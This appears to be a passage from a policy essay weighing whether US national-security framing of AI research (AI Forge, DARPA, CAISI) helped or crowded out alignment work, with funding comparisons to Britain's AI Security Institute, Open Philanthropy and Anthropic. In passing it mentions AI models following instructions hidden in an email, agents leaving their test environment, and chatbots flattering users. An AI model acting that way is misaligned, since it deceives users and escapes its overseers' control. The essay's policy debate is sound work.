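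This is a plausible account of how one small office uses its time, but there are good objections to applying it to American research as a whole.

One view is that the national security rationale brought alignment researchers support they had lacked. AI Forge offers university teams large-scale computing power and access to leading models, which few universities can afford. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats the opacity of AI models as a serious national security risk in itself, an argument likely to persuade legislators who would ignore one based on alignment. The evidence for better access is fairly good. The evidence for more money is weaker, because a research agenda does not show how much DARPA will spend or whether the NSF will cut something else to pay its share.

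The two kinds of research also overlap considerably. A soldier and an ordinary user both need a model that does what they ask, stops when they tell it to, and does not follow instructions hidden in an email. Britain offers the best evidence that a government can pursue both. Five months after ministers renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The institute's budget, about eight times CAISI's, presumably made it easier to fund both.

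The overlap is smaller for subjects that a military buyer does not need. A defense agency has more interest in whether an agent stays inside its test environment than in whether a chatbot flatters a lonely customer, although flattery also fails to serve what the person really wants. Research on discrimination and synthetic media was dropped from federal documents in 2025, and DARPA's three fields are unlikely to restore it. If security framing crowded out any research, it is more likely to have been those subjects than interpretability or control, but the revised partner agreement suggests that officials removed discrimination and synthetic media for political reasons.

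Another objection is that the government was never the main source of money or ideas. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million, or four years of CAISI's budget, on that one call. CAISI's annual budget would cover a little over two hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of Anthropic's spending goes to building and selling models, so this comparison does not show that Anthropic spends more on alignment than the government does. Companies also helped write the government's agenda. Eight leading AI companies joined AI chiefs from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies at the January 2026 workshop where participants agreed on the AI Forge research problems.

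Private funding only partly answers the crowding-out argument, because companies may neglect research that would delay their products or embarrass them, and a foundation cannot order a developer to open its models to outsiders. Public research is most valuable where private funders have the least reason or ability to act. A government that followed the companies' priorities too closely would lose that value, whatever law it relied on.

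The figures support the claims that CAISI's public evaluations since mid-2025 have concentrated on Chinese models and hacking, and that the office has had too little money to cover every danger well. They cannot show that alignment research would have received more under another law, because nobody has a record of federal spending on it by year. They also cannot show that security framing increased the total. CAISI could easily settle part of the dispute by publishing the subjects and dates of its more than 40 evaluations, without naming the models or revealing test questions.
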